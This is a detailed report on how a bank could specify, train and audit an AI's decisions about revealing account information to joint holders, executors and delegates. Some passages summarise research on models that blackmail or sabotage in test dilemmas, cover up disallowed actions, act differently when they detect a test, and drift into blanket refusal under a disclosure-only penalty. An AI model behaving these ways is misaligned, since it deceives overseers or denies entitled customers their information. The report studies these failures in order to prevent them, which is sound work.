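The scorer searched for exact pieces of forbidden content, such as another person's balance in various number formats. It would catch "she has £8,200" but could miss "she has plenty put by", or a refusal that confirms she has an account. Huyut tested models that a bank could run on its own computers and switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so the largest current models might do better.

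The same agents were much worse at rules about dates. In every set-up they correctly handled only 67% to 71% of the cases about withdrawing from a credit agreement, mostly because they miscounted a 14-day limit. This is another reason to have the software gate, not the model, work out which years of statements a joint holder may see.

None of these tests settles how an AI would treat an executor or a customer whose partner is watching. In a small test, Van Kempen and colleagues asked two consumer chatbots questions about a dead user, and Tabassum and colleagues tested safety advice for people being stalked. Neither study gave the AI a set of bank accounts and an authority record. The most direct way for a bank to find out what its own AI would tell a son about his late father's savings is to run that conversation twice, once with the son as executor and once with his sister as executor.

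## Writing the disclosure standard and training a model to follow it

A bank has to write down the right answer before it can score such a conversation or train a model on it. The rule "Don't share other customers' information" is too broad, because an AI that followed it literally would refuse to show Ben the joint statement. With a useful standard, everyone who considers the same question and records reaches the same answer, or can at least see where they may reasonably differ.

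### An ordered procedure

The procedure below is a proposal. Tests outside banking support parts of it, such as withholding records from the model until a program has checked the customer's details, but the full procedure has not been tested in a bank.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| 1. Verify the person | Software |
| 2. Read the authority record, and fetch only what it allows | Software |
| 3. Split the request into separate facts | The model |
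| 4. Test each fact against each recipient | Software if the right rests on ownership or a recorded permission, the model if it rests on need |
| 5. Check whether the answer could harm someone | Software for recorded safety flags, trained staff for suspicions |
| 6. Answer, answer in part, or pass to a person | The model writes, and software checks the reply before it goes out |

The first two steps come before the model sees any records, so that it has nothing to leak to an impostor. The harm check comes after the entitlement test because it can only remove facts from the list or change how the bank delivers them. A sympathetic story, such as one about a sick mother, therefore cannot add facts to the list.

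Steps 1 and 2 belong in software because their results, such as whether the mandate covers the savings account, don't depend on how the customer words the request. Language models are also inconsistent. An abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) reports that GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks went from 1 to 40. They reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, and the model leaked different details from one run to the next. But a fixed rule gives the wrong result every time it relies on a wrong record, as when Lloyds held the wrong address for Mr B. Staff therefore need a quick way to correct records, but the model shouldn't be able to overrule them.

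Step 3 needs judgement because customers don't name the database field they want. "What's going on with the card?" might be about a balance, a fraud check or a lost PIN. A bank could make customers choose from a menu instead, but then it would have little need for a language model.

Step 4 depends on where a person's right to see information comes from. Ben may see an entry on the joint account because he owns the account, and software can look that up. A carer may see what she needs to pay the bills, but no table lists every need in advance, so the model has to judge them. It can decide that she needs less than her record allows, but it can't give her more than the record allows.

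In step 5, software can apply a fixed rule to a recorded safety flag and remove an address before the model sees it. Suspicions that arise during a conversation are wrong too often to trigger automatic action, so the model should only pass them to trained staff.

The last check, in step 6, easily catches a forbidden name, amount or address, but it may need a second model to catch a paraphrase. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a module of this kind, PrivacyChecker, which developers can add to an AI agent without retraining it.

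### A declined card and an empty account

Suppose Ben tries to pay £60 in a supermarket with his joint account card, and the bank declines the payment. The account holds £12. Anna normally transfers £900 into it from her own account on the first of each month, but this month the transfer failed because her account was empty. Ben asks the bank's AI, "Why was my card declined?"

He passes the identity check, and his authority record covers the joint account only. A full explanation would contain five facts:

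| Fact | May Ben know it? |
|---|---|
| The joint account didn't have enough money for the payment | Yes |
| Its balance is £12 | Yes |
| No £900 has arrived from Anna this month | Yes, because the joint statement shows what has arrived |
| Anna's bank tried to send the £900 and the payment failed | No |
| Anna's own account is empty | No |

The AI can reply, "The payment didn't go through because the joint account has £12 in it. Would you like to see recent payments in and out?" If Ben then asks whether Anna's £900 has come, the AI tells him that the money hasn't reached the joint account this month. If he asks why, the AI can say that it can only discuss the joint account. It would say the same if Anna had cancelled the payment on purpose.

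Whether the AI should mention the missing £900 before Ben asks is a matter of judgement. Mentioning it would help him find the problem sooner, but it would also direct a possibly angry man's attention to Anna. Offering him the list is the better default, because he can open it and see the gap himself. The reply then needn't change if Anna's record has a safety flag.

The bank could still compromise this answer with a carelessly designed tool. If the payment system returned "expected credit unpaid, insufficient funds in account ending 4471" as the reason for the decline, the model would see Anna's secret. The gate has to remove that note in step 2.

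### Training with a reward for telling and a penalty for leaking

A bank could put the whole procedure into the model's instructions, but a prompt alone still doesn't reliably produce a partial answer like the one to Ben. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier on Security, models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing. Newer results are better, but the remaining failures have led researchers to try training.

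Training a model to follow a disclosure standard mostly relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same request, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to disclosure. The model first reasons about whether sharing each personal detail is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, and then writes the reply.

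GPT-4 generated the training cases. Each has a task, a recipient, details that the task requires and details that the AI should withhold, all mixed together without labels. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the reward:

```
R  =  (required details present / all required details)
      − (restricted details present / all restricted details)

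R  =  −1 if the answer breaks the required format
```

In Ben's case, the shortage and the balance count as required, and the failed payment and Anna's empty account count as restricted. The good reply scores 2/2 − 0/2 = 1. A reply that tells him everything scores 2/2 − 2/2 = 0, and a blanket refusal scores 0/2 − 0/2 = 0, so the reward doesn't favor either extreme.

The researchers trained six small models on 590 cases and tested them on 73 others. Mistral 7B had the best result. The share of its answers that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 24.5% to 73.4%. All six improved on this measure, although two became slightly less likely to include everything required. On PrivacyLens, the older benchmark of AI agents with tools, training reduced leaks by up to 40%.

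The scoring program only searches for keywords, so it is easy to inspect but crude. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) examined the 729 cases and found 37 with contradictory rewards. In a hotel booking, for example, "250 attendees" was both a required detail and a restricted one. A model can also paraphrase restricted information. If the restricted string were "3 Quay Street", the model could reply "she's moved down by the harbour" without being penalised.

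The cases are also based on three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality and consent. Ben's right to the joint balance is based on a fourth, entitlement, so a bank that reused the data would have to add cases that cover entitlement.

### Why a penalty for disclosure alone teaches refusal

Suppose a bank trains its AI on 100 requests, and the person asking is entitled to the answer in all but 20 of them. The table compares three ways of behaving under three penalties. A lower total is better.

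| What the AI does | Wrongful disclosures | Wrongful withholdings | Penalty for disclosures only | Equal penalty for both | Disclosure counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Answers everyone | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Judges each case, with a few errors | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

If the bank penalises only disclosures, refusing everyone scores best, and training will push the model towards it. Penalising both errors makes careful judgement the best of the three. The bank can reasonably give a disclosure more weight, as long as that weight is below 38. At 38, the careful AI's penalty is 2 × 38 + 4 = 80, the same as for blanket refusal, and at any higher weight the model would again do best by refusing everyone.

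A single weight also makes all disclosures count equally, although telling Ben where Anna lives may be hundreds of times worse than telling him which shop she used. The bank should withhold Anna's address from the model and use the reward to discourage less harmful disclosures, rather than raise the weight for every disclosure to cover the worst one.

The AI can also pass a request to a person, so the reward needs a price for that. Let *p* be the probability that the person is entitled to a fact. Suppose a wrongful disclosure costs 5, a wrongful withholding costs 1 and a transfer costs 0.2:

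```
expected cost of telling       =  5 × (1 − p)
expected cost of withholding   =  1 × p
cost of passing to a person    =  0.2
```

Telling has the lowest expected penalty when *p* is above 96%, withholding has the lowest when *p* is below 20%, and in between the AI should transfer the request. The AI could avoid every penalty by transferring all requests if transfers carried no penalty, but it would never transfer one if the penalty were as large as that for a wrongful withholding. These weights are invented for illustration, and a bank would have to choose its own and defend them.

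### Learning from people's judgements

Tamber and colleagues replaced the keyword lists with human opinion. They built 1,350 scenarios in which an AI agent has to send a message or post something, choosing ones in which current models leaked. About a quarter involve finance. For each scenario, people recruited online compared two AI-written messages, marked whether each leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed, and said which they preferred and why. The 599 participants wrote 3,516 assessments.

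The researchers turned people's assessments into a reward in two ways. In one, they trained a separate reward model on people's preferences and the "leaks" labels, but left out the "omits" labels because they were too sparse. In the other, a judge model used people's assessments of the two original messages, including their written reasons, as guidance when comparing new messages for the same scenario.

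Leaving out one kind of error had the expected effect. For Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model, the table shows the share of messages with each error and the share with neither.

| Training | Leaks | Omits something needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Keyword reward from Lan and colleagues | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model without "omits" labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
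| Judge guided by people's assessments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The keyword reward and the reward model reduced leaks partly by withholding more of what the task needed. The judge achieved nearly the lowest leak rate without withholding more. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the keyword reward came with its own training cases, which were less like the test. Even the best version of this small model leaked information, withheld something the task needed, or did both in two-thirds of its messages.

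GPT-5.5, a larger model without this training, did much better. It avoided both errors in 63.2% of cases with an ordinary prompt and 70.7% with one that stressed privacy. All six commercial models improved with the privacy prompt, but Claude Opus 4.7 also omitted needed information more often, 16.5% of the time instead of 10.8%. A bank would therefore do better to start with a strong model and a clear written standard than to train a small model from scratch.

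Two details of the method wouldn't suit a bank. To keep the model from resorting to very short messages, the researchers penalised any message less than half as long as the originals, but the right reply to an impostor is often one sentence. The people who marked omissions saw only the two messages, not the documents behind them, so they could hardly notice a fact missing from both. A bank's labellers would have to see the account record to identify wrongful withholding.

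### Training against a counterpart who draws inferences

Neither reward above directly tests what the recipient can work out. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, added a second language model for that purpose. The AI being trained acts for someone, such as a tenant negotiating with a landlord. The counterpart reads the conversation but not the tenant's private details, and tries to reconstruct them. A judge then compares its guesses with the truth and scores how well the reply served the tenant:

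```
R  =  U − 0.5 × L
```

U is the usefulness of the reply, from 0 to 1. L is the share of private facts the counterpart could recover, with serious facts counting up to three times as much as minor ones.

Training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's L from 37.0% to 5.6% and raised its usefulness from 58.1% to 62.8%. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, had an L of 11.3% and a usefulness of 65.8%. The inference step mattered, because another model, Qwen3-4B, had leakage 22.6 percentage points higher when the researchers trained it by checking replies directly against the list of secrets than when they used the counterpart. The models kept most of their improvement when tested against a counterpart that wasn't used in training. Most of the remaining leaks occurred when the AI added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

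A model trained to withhold information might learn to lie instead. Huang and colleagues checked samples of 500 replies and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%. The rates were similar before and after training.

This method is the closest fit for the declined-card problem, in which Ben may infer what the AI doesn't tell him, but a bank would have to adapt it considerably. The counterpart in the study starts knowing nothing, whereas Ben knows Anna's habits and can read the joint statement, so the bank should give its own counterpart the same knowledge. Ben is also a customer with rights of his own. The study excludes cases in which the law requires disclosure, and suggests that software around the model could enforce those disclosures.

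The weight of 0.5 is also too low. A perfectly useful reply that exposes every secret scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a refusal that achieves nothing scores 0. That ranking may be tolerable in a negotiation over rent, but not when the secret is where Anna lives.

A bank could adapt the idea, though this is also untested, by running Ben's conversation in two versions, one in which Anna has a savings account and one in which she doesn't. The counterpart would read the AI's reply and guess which version it came from. If it guessed right more than half the time over many conversations, the replies would be revealing whether Anna has the account, even if each one looked innocent.

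### Where the right answers could come from

All of these rewards require someone to have decided which facts the AI should share. For a bank, most labels can come from the law and the bank's own policy, though labels made from a policy will repeat its mistakes. A program can take an authority record, change the recipient or the account, and produce thousands of cases with known answers. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, training models to treat privacy and safety as compliance with established standards.

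Ombudsman decisions can expose such mistakes, because they describe real disputes and give reasons. The bank should label each case with what its staff ought to have done, given what they knew at the time, rather than with the size of the award. Mrs R's £250, for instance, is a poor guide to how serious a mistake Virgin Money's letter was. Decisions also cover only people who complained, so they include few customers who gave up after a refusal.

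Staff who handle bereavements, powers of attorney and fraud can supply answers for the ordinary cases. The bank should have them label new cases and explain each answer, rather than train the model on recordings of old calls, which include the shortcuts staff took. Survivors of financial abuse can judge what a controlling partner would notice in a reply, which the other sources don't cover well. They shouldn't have to decide points of law or describe their own experiences. A small group can't speak for all survivors, so if one of them warns about a reply, the bank should review it even if the others disagree.

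Members of the public are less suited to this than to Tamber and colleagues' scenarios. They can tell a bank what customers expect, but most wouldn't know that a health and welfare power of attorney gives no access to a bank account.

### Disagreement, and different countries

People will disagree about some labels. In *PrivacyAlign*, two people agreed 78.4% of the time about whether a message leaked information and 75.8% of the time about whether it omitted something. But people marked omissions on only about one message in six, so they would often have agreed about omissions by chance. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.56 for leaks and 0.12 for omissions.

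A majority vote would hide why reviewers disagree, and the right response depends on the reason. If two reviewers differ because the case omits whether the mandate is still valid, someone should rewrite the case. If they read the bank's policy differently, the person responsible for the policy should decide and record the ruling. If they understand both the case and the policy and still differ, as they might about volunteering the missing £900, training can reward either answer. But if one of those answers could put somebody in danger, the correct label is to pass the request to a person.

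Differences between countries are easier to handle if the model doesn't have to memorise them. The US and the UK, for example, have different rules on revealing suspicious activity reports. Software should select the rules based on the country recorded for the account, not the customer's language or present location, and give them to the model. Training can then include cases that are identical except for the country, so that the model learns to apply the rules it is given. Lan's dissertation similarly suggests swapping the lists of required and restricted details for each organisation, but leaves this to future work. Where two countries' laws might both apply, staff should decide.

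### Whether the training carries over to new cases

A bank can't write a case for every family, so it needs the model to apply what it has learned to people it has never seen. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The training problem is much the same here, though their study wasn't about privacy.

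The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. Its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the training conversations also explained its values and reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. This result depended on the quality of the AI's answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

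A bank could imitate this by training its AI to advise staff on difficult disclosures, with full reasons, as well as to answer customers. But the replies in Kutasov and colleagues' data included the explanation, and an AI can't tell Ben that it is withholding an address because Anna is afraid of him. The reasons would have to go into a private record instead, and nobody knows whether a model would learn as much from them there.

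The evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of the tests didn't reduce bad behaviour on separate automated audits. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December note from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, that Claude and other AI systems have shown notable unwanted behaviour, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey argues that researchers need to look inside models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI systems devise training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the systems hadn't trained against, in longer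 conversations and on larger models.

However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure well. Disclosure on shared accounts has no such benchmark, so a bank shouldn't count on similar results. It could test whether its own training generalizes by leaving out a whole relationship, for example training on joint holders and attorneys and then testing on executors. If the model does well only on the relationships it was trained on, the bank should send executors' requests to staff until it has trained and tested the model on those too.

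## Auditing disclosure decisions before and after release

A model's training results show only how it handled the cases its trainers chose, so auditors have to estimate how often the AI will tell real customers too much or too little, and whether some customers fare worse than others.

### Changing one fact at a time

Paired cases are two test conversations that differ in one fact. The changed fact should change the answer in a decisive pair but not in a control pair. Suppose Ruth has a mandate to pay her mother Margaret's household bills, and she asks the bank's AI whether the gas payment has gone out. The AI should refuse if Margaret revoked the mandate yesterday, but it should answer as before if only Ruth's surname or accent is different.

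| Starting case | Changed fact | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth has a mandate and asks about the gas bill | Margaret has revoked the mandate | Yes |
| The same | Ruth's sex, accent or surname | No |
| Ben asks for this month's joint payments | He left the joint account last month | Yes |
| Ben asks for the joint balance | Anna has a savings account of her own | No |
| Daniel, the executor, asks for a balance at death | The will names his sister instead | Yes |
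| The same | Daniel makes spelling mistakes | No |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted both kinds of test from software engineering to language models. Control pairs are easy to check because auditors can compare the two replies without knowing the right answer. But an AI that gives the same wrong answer twice will pass these tests, so the audit also needs decisive pairs.

*HOLogicBench* (2026) applies the method to 250 legal and financial cases. Each case has one edit that changes the correct decision and one that preserves it, with the rules unchanged. The researchers checked that all 500 edits had the intended effect. A bank can use a program to run the same check on its own edits wherever the correct decision depends only on the authority record.

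If the auditors change Ruth to Robert in the conversation, they also need to change the name in the authority record, or the AI will be right to refuse him. To test accents, they can have several speakers read the same script. If the speech recognition mishears one speaker's postcode and the bank turns away a genuine customer as a result, the audit should count the refusal, even though the language model isn't at fault.

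### Measuring both errors

Four rates cover the main ways to fail:

```
D  =  conversations that revealed a forbidden fact
      / conversations in which the AI could have revealed one

W  =  conversations that withheld a fact the person was entitled to
      / conversations in which the person asked for such a fact

M  =  decisive pairs with at least one wrong answer
      / all decisive pairs

F  =  control pairs in which the decision changed
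      / all control pairs
```

D is the rate of wrongful disclosure and W is the rate of wrongful withholding. An AI that refused everyone would score 0% on D and 100% on W, while one that answered everyone would score 100% on D and 0% on W. Both would score a perfect 0% on F, but 100% on M.

For D, a conversation fails if the AI leaks even one fact. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a test of AI agents that send users' details to outside tools, scores disclosure the same way. Its scorer searches only the structured data that the agent sends, not the surrounding prose. A bank has to search the prose too, because that is what the customer reads.

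The direction of the flips matters as well as their number. Suppose 40 of 1,000 control pairs change when the auditors replace an English surname with a Nigerian one. If the AI refuses only the Nigerian name in 22 pairs and only the English name in 18, the flips may be random. If the split is 35 to 5, they almost certainly aren't. McNemar's test compares the two counts, *b* and *c*:

```
χ²  =  (b − c)² / (b + c)

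22 and 18:   4² / 40  =   0.4
35 and 5:   30² / 40  =  22.5
```

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the surname made no difference.

*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) used this test to measure how explicit permission to disclose a personal detail affects a model's disclosures. On tasks that didn't need the detail, permission raised the disclosure rate from 38.0% to 75.0%. The model disclosed the detail only with permission in 7,223 pairs, and only without it in 724. A bank should therefore add control pairs that widen a delegate's permissions without changing the question. For example, if Margaret lets Ruth see her savings, the AI still shouldn't mention them when Ruth asks about gas.

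Language models can also answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so some decisions would flip even if nobody changed the name. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the two effects separately, by repeating the same prompt and by changing irrelevant details. Auditors can likewise run each unedited conversation twice and compare the resulting flip rate with F.

### What a clean result proves

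Suppose an AI makes no wrongful disclosures in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ  =  0.05
p  =  1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about one in 1,000.

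*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. The table shows the result of this calculation for a million conversations in which the AI could have leaked information.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrongful disclosures in a million such conversations |
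|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower. But small tests do miss real problems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass a 520-prompt test without a failure 59.4% of the time.

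If the audit finds a failure, the bank needs more trials to support the same claim. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. For a rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the figures are about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300. If the bank changes the AI after a failure, it should test the new version on fresh cases, since passing the old ones may show only that someone fixed those cases.

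The trials must also be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated runs of one task as independent trials, and warns that a reported 0% means little without the number of trials. If a bank writes 100 situations and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 conversations but perhaps only 100 independent tests, so the cautious limit is 3/100, or 3%.

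An overall failure rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. If only 30 of the 3,000 conversations involve executors, the true failure rate for executors could still be as high as about 10% even if the test finds no failures. A bank that wants to make a claim about executors therefore needs a large enough sample of them.

For the worst disclosures, such as revealing a hidden address, even 30,000 trials without a leak give little reassurance, so the bank should also test the software that keeps the address from the model.

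### Why one try is not enough

Impostors, like customers, can ask again if they don't like the answer. At Permanent TSB, 51 calls were traced to the impostor. If an AI leaks on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 51 calls is 1 − 0.98⁵¹, or 64%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models could answer 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images, so the figures don't predict a bank's error rate. The method still suits disclosure audits well, because a family of variants is much like a set of control pairs.

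In Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues' *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the researchers ran customer-service and research tasks five times each on 15 models, and also reworded the instructions. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The paper scores consistency like this, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task:

```
consistency  =  average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks
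```

An agent that succeeds every time scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. But an agent that always fails, such as one that leaks Anna's address on every run, also scores 1, so a bank that used this measure would have to report it alongside D and W.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. They also suggest that firms require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use. A bank should set these levels before it sees the results, separately for each relationship and each of the two errors. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to launch could pick an average that looks good enough.

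### Wrong answer keys

An AI can also fail a test because the test is wrong. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined nine public tests in which models apply written rules to cases. They found errors in the answer keys, the scoring programs and the information given to the models.

In one case, a model had to work out how much of a $48,900 car Arizona law protected from the owners' creditors. The law protects $15,000 for one vehicle and lets spouses combine their allowances. A hidden field listed the owners as married, which would make the answer $30,000, but the text shown to the model never explicitly mentioned a marriage, and the official answer was $15,000. A model would therefore have been marked wrong for assuming the owners were married and right if it missed the marriage.

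Disclosure cases are prone to the same fault. The person who writes a case may know that Ruth's mandate is still valid but forget to put this in the record the AI sees. Before using a case, the bank should show a colleague exactly what the AI will see and ask them for the answer. A program can also search for groups of identical cases with different answers. Xiao and Cai found 279 such groups in one benchmark.

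Errors in scoring programs can distort results even more. One program deleted decimal points, so it read a tax bill of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting the program, including its treatment of zero, raised the number of accepted answers for each of three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, though the answers themselves hadn't changed. Another program left out questions that a model failed to answer in the required format. Counting those as failures cut one model's score from 58.0% to 47.2%. A bank should likewise count dropped calls and unreadable replies as failures, because otherwise an AI could score higher by crashing on hard questions.

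A third scorer gave full marks to replies that reported the right costs but reversed the judgement about whether the budget covered them. A disclosure scorer that checked only for the right balance would similarly pass a reply that gave it to the wrong person.

Banking tests have had errors too. An earlier version of the τ banking benchmark could fail an AI for making one extra valid lookup that changed no business records. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a related benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them. Xiao and Cai's findings show that auditors should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. The findings can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because Xiao and Cai chose many of their examples deliberately and relied partly on AI models to review them.

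### Biased graders and models that recognise a test

Human reviewers typically check fewer than 5% of a contact centre's calls, so firms increasingly use language models to grade the rest. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 such graders on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed details that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the employee's name, religion or level of politeness, and counted how often a yes-or-no verdict flipped.

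Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Information about the employee's past performance had the strongest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. Telling the graders to be fair helped only modestly, and accurate graders were not necessarily fair. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells contact-centre software, but their results are unfavourable to this kind of product.

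The study varied the employee's identity, style of speech and background information, such as past performance and coaching notes. A bank would also need to vary the customer's name, sex and accent. A biased grader can make a fair AI look biased, or hide a real bias. If the AI gives Ruth and Rashida the same reply but the grader marks only one reply as wrong, the fault is the grader's. Auditors can detect this by giving the grader conversations that differ only in the customer's name. They should also withhold the AI's previous scores from the grader, and have people who don't know the grader's verdicts regrade a random sample.

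Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its test results will look better than its performance with customers. Disclosure tests contain plenty of clues, such as a made-up bank, round balances and a secret in every record.

The bank can remove many of these clues by building test cases from real conversations, with the personal details replaced, and by including many cases that contain nothing sensitive. It can also check whether the AI recognises tests by running the same case twice with only one clue changed, for example by renaming a customer from "Test User 17" to "Helen Marsh". Before release, the bank can run the new AI on live questions without sending its replies, while the existing service answers the customers. If the AI makes many more errors on live questions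 than in the test, the test was too easy or too easy to recognise.

Staff might instead approve each reply during a pilot. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that a clean record under such review may reflect the reviewer's skill rather than the agent's. The bank should therefore count an AI error whenever staff correct a draft, even though no customer saw that draft.

### What to log

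Once the AI is in use, auditors need to reconstruct why it told someone something. A log entry for Ruth's question might look like this:

```
Request:         has the gas bill been paid?
Person:          Ruth, verified by approval in the app
Authority:       third-party mandate, version 3: household bills
Facts fetched:   one payment to the gas supplier
Facts released:  date and amount
Facts withheld:  none
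Reason:          within authority
System:          versions of the model, instructions and gate
Outcome:         answered
```

Auditors need the version numbers to judge the answer by the record that applied at the time, since Margaret may change the mandate next week. The software gate should write most of the entry because it reads the record and supplies the model with information from it. The log can list types of fact instead of repeating balances and addresses. Auditors will still need the full conversation to catch paraphrases, but the bank can store it separately and let fewer people open it.

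Auditors need to check the reasons a model gives for its decisions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that explanations of a model's behaviour are often compelling but partly wrong, and tests them by editing the prompt. Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing Ruth is that her mandate has expired. Auditors can rerun the conversation several times with a valid mandate. If the model still refuses her just as often, the expired mandate wasn't the real reason.

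### Finding the rare cases

A simple random sample would mostly contain people asking about their own accounts. Suppose a bank has a million conversations a month and can review 2,000. If 500 of the million involve executors, the sample will contain about one of them. The bank can instead sample each group separately and scale up the results:

| Who asked | Conversations | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in the month |
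|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole holders | 940,000 | 800 | 0 | 0, but possibly about 3,500 |
| Joint holders | 55,000 | 500 | 5 | 550 |
| Delegates | 4,500 | 400 | 12 | 135 |
| Executors | 500 | 300 | 15 | 25 |

In these invented figures, executors have the highest error rate, at 5%, but sole holders add the most uncertainty to the estimated total of errors. Reviewers found no errors in 800 of the sole holders' conversations, but a rate too low to show up in that sample could still mean many errors across all 940,000. The bank might review more sole holders' conversations to narrow the estimate, and more executors' conversations to find out what is going wrong.

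Auditors should also review conversations that seem risky, such as a refusal followed by a second login, or a request for a new address after a separation. They should leave these conversations out of the error-rate calculation, because a sample chosen for risk will overstate how often errors occur.

Any sample of conversations will miss some kinds of mistake. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of conversations reviewed. If six kinds each appeared once in a random sample of 2,000, the estimate is 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this probability that stays valid however long testing continues. A bank can use such a limit to decide when to stop testing.

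### Complaints, reversals and silence

Complaints can reveal errors that the sample missed, but they are a poor measure of wrongful withholding. A joint holder may believe the AI when it says she can't have the balance. A widower may not know that the bank should have given him a figure. People the AI turned away may not have a customer login to complain through. A fall in complaints after a bank makes its AI stricter could therefore mean that more people have given up.

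The bank can check the AI's refusals by looking for reversals, where a member of staff later gives someone the information the AI refused them. To find these, it can follow a random sample of refusals for a month and see who rang back, went to a branch or sent a document. If someone got the answer after sending a new mandate, the AI was right to refuse them. If they got it with nothing new, either the AI or the employee was probably wrong. For people who never came back, reviewers have to judge the refusal from the record. Staff can also pose as executors or carers on test accounts, where the bank already knows whether the AI should refuse.

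The bank should correct the cause of each confirmed error, whether that is the model, the authority record or the written policy. It can then turn the case into a new pair. It should use some of these pairs for training and keep others only for testing, because training the model on every known mistake would leave the auditors with no fair test.

A reviewer who finds a wrongful disclosure needs to tell the data protection team at once rather than wait for a monthly review, because the bank may have only 72 hours to notify the regulator. The team also has to decide how to tell the person affected, and a letter to a shared home could make the harm worse.

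### When the audit itself is dangerous

An audit log can leak information that the AI withheld. Suppose the AI refuses to give Anna's new address to Ben, and the log entry for his conversation reads "withheld: safety flag". Ben could learn about the flag if he asks for a copy of his personal data and the bank includes the entry, or if a friend who works there tells him.

The ordinary log of Ben's conversation should therefore use the same reason code for every request for another person's address, such as "outside this person's access". The bank can keep the safety reason in a separate record that only a small trained team can open. A link to that record in the ordinary log could reveal the flag, so the bank should store the link in the restricted record.

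Auditing can itself expose private information. The bank should replace names before most reviews, stop staff from opening the records of people they know, and log who reads each record. It shouldn't send Anna a survey about her recent conversation if Ben reads her email. The same limits should apply to an outside grading company, which usually doesn't need to know who the customers are.

If too much is removed, though, a reviewer may not see the safety flag and may mark a correct refusal as wrongful withholding. Training on that label would teach the AI to reveal the address. The small team should grade the flagged cases and return only a verdict.

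### What regulators expect

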